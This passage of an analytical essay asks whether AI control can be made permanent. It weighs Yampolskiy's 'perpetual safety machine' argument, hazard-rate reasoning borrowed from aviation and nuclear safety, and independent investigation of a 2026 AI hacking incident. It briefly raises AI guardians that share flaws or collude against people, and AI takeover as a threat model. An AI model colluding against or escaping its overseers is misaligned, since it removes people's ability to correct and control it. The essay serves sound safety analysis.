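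A reader of the article raised a shared cause of failure that is harder to guard against. In this scenario, a civilisation has permanently committed itself to maximising happiness. One of its AIs finds a convincing but wrong argument for a more efficient way of producing happiness, and the argument exploits a flaw in how all the civilisation's AIs reason. The stored goal is intact, but every AI misapplies it, so a majority vote among them would confirm the mistake.

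One reply was that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative", restricting most AIs to narrow jobs and letting none of them do anything resembling philosophy, though the same reply called this a bad idea. The older technologies became safer because people discovered and corrected mistakes, and these restrictions would also make that harder. The institution's dominance would have a similar effect, because an institution without rivals has no outside investigators.

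The error-correction argument makes it plausible that random data decay sets no practical lower limit on the hazard. But the disasters at Fukushima and on the 737 MAX came from mistakes in design and judgement, and error correction would preserve mistakes of that kind in a safeguard.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that people will have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. The blog Cold Takes argues that this century could shape the very long-term future, but its post *Weak point in “most important century”* lists the idea of societies that stay stable for billions of years among the weakest points of that argument.

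### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy thinks it is impossible to control a superintelligence indefinitely. He says this would take a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with a perpetual motion machine. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compared the task to writing the most complex software ever on the first try with no bugs, then keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence and would use narrow AI for specific problems such as curing diseases.

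*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into premises. They are that AI systems will keep changing themselves and will meet people who want to misuse them, that an existential failure allows no second chance, that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely, and that mathematical verification can't provide complete certainty, especially for a system that rewrites itself.

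The comparison with perpetual motion is the weakest part, because perpetual motion would break a law of physics, but no known law prevents a hazard rate from falling forever. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) states a "Fundamental Thesis of Security", that every security system eventually fails, and adds that if yours hasn't, "just wait longer". The thesis is true if the hazard is constant, but if the hazard falls fast enough, the system has a real chance of never failing. The thesis also can't be refuted, because any record without a failure can be called too short.

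Requiring zero bugs is also too strict. Nuclear plants have many faults every year without melting a core, because one fault alone rarely causes a disaster. A 99% chance of lasting a hundred years requires a constant hazard of about 1 in 10,000 a year. That isn't an extreme target, since an airliner in the safer countries already has only about a fifth of that risk.

But airlines needed decades of crashes to get that far. If a superintelligence has to be safe on the first try, its developers can't make it safe the same way. This part of Yampolskiy's argument is much stronger than the rest, and it doesn't depend on the safeguard having to work forever.

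A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* agreed that people can't control much more intelligent systems for long, but thought the systems might control themselves. The commenter argued that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same logic would apply to humanity's control of itself. That is a good objection to the general claim that no changing system can stay safe.

Yampolskiy said on the podcast The Great Simplification that nobody has created a safe human either, but that people have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain a dangerous individual. A far more intelligent system would end that balance. The remaining question is whether several AI systems could restrain one another. If they could, a group of guardians might be safer than one, although systems with the same training might make the same mistakes or cooperate against people.

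Other colleagues reply to Yampolskiy that AI will help make AI safe. It may, but the AI used for this would first need to be trustworthy. Yampolskiy accepts that some types of control may be possible in certain situations, but he thinks partial control is probably not enough in most cases.

### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

AI researchers already use the older industries as models. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel and compares reactor meltdowns with a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals for "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that certain risks are below preset thresholds.

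*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites American regulation of medical devices, in which the regulator considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients are exposed. Clinical trials provide data for these estimates. An AI takeover has never happened, so the corresponding estimates would have to come mostly from models and expert judgement. Even for nuclear power, which has had real accidents, estimates of the core melt rate still differ fivefold.

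Safety cases are another practice borrowed from these industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training, which makes sense because an AI system can do harm before anyone decides to release it. A safety case for a permanent guardian would be difficult to make because the context would include future centuries that nobody can describe. Someone would have to renew the case regularly and be able to shut the guardian down if the case no longer held.

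Incident investigation has also started. OpenAI and outside evaluators published reports on the hacking incident in August 2026. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

That is far less access than air accident investigators get. One reader of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. Common Dreams quotes two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body that can compel AI companies to provide documents and testimony. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*,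 METR itself wants independent investigators to establish whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the planned fixes address the cause. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of this kind while it strengthened its safeguards. This resembles grounding a fleet after a crash. OpenAI could pause the run because nobody's safety depended on it, whereas people's safety would depend on a guardian in service.

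AI developers can still learn from survivable accidents, but perhaps not for long. One of the three investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Why there is no AI trend to extrapolate

AI doesn't seem to have an agreed exposure measure comparable to flights or reactor-years. Hours of work by AI agents are one candidate, but an hour is more dangerous when the agent is more capable and has wider access to computers. Analysts would also have to decide whether to count an attack involving hundreds of agents as one failure or hundreds. They already disagree about whether to count Fukushima as one core melt or three.

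A growing number of incidents is hard to interpret without a measure of exposure. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted in 2016 that AI failures would become more frequent and more serious. If incidents increased fivefold while use increased tenfold, the prediction about frequency would be correct even though the rate had halved. Better detection could also raise the count without a change in the danger.

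Even with a good measure, a trend would take years to detect. Suppose there are ten comparable incidents in the first year, use stays constant, and the rate falls by 7% a year. An even chance of finding a statistically significant decline would require about 11 years of data, and an 80% chance about 15. AI is changing so quickly that the systems at the end of those 15 years would probably have little in common with those at the start.
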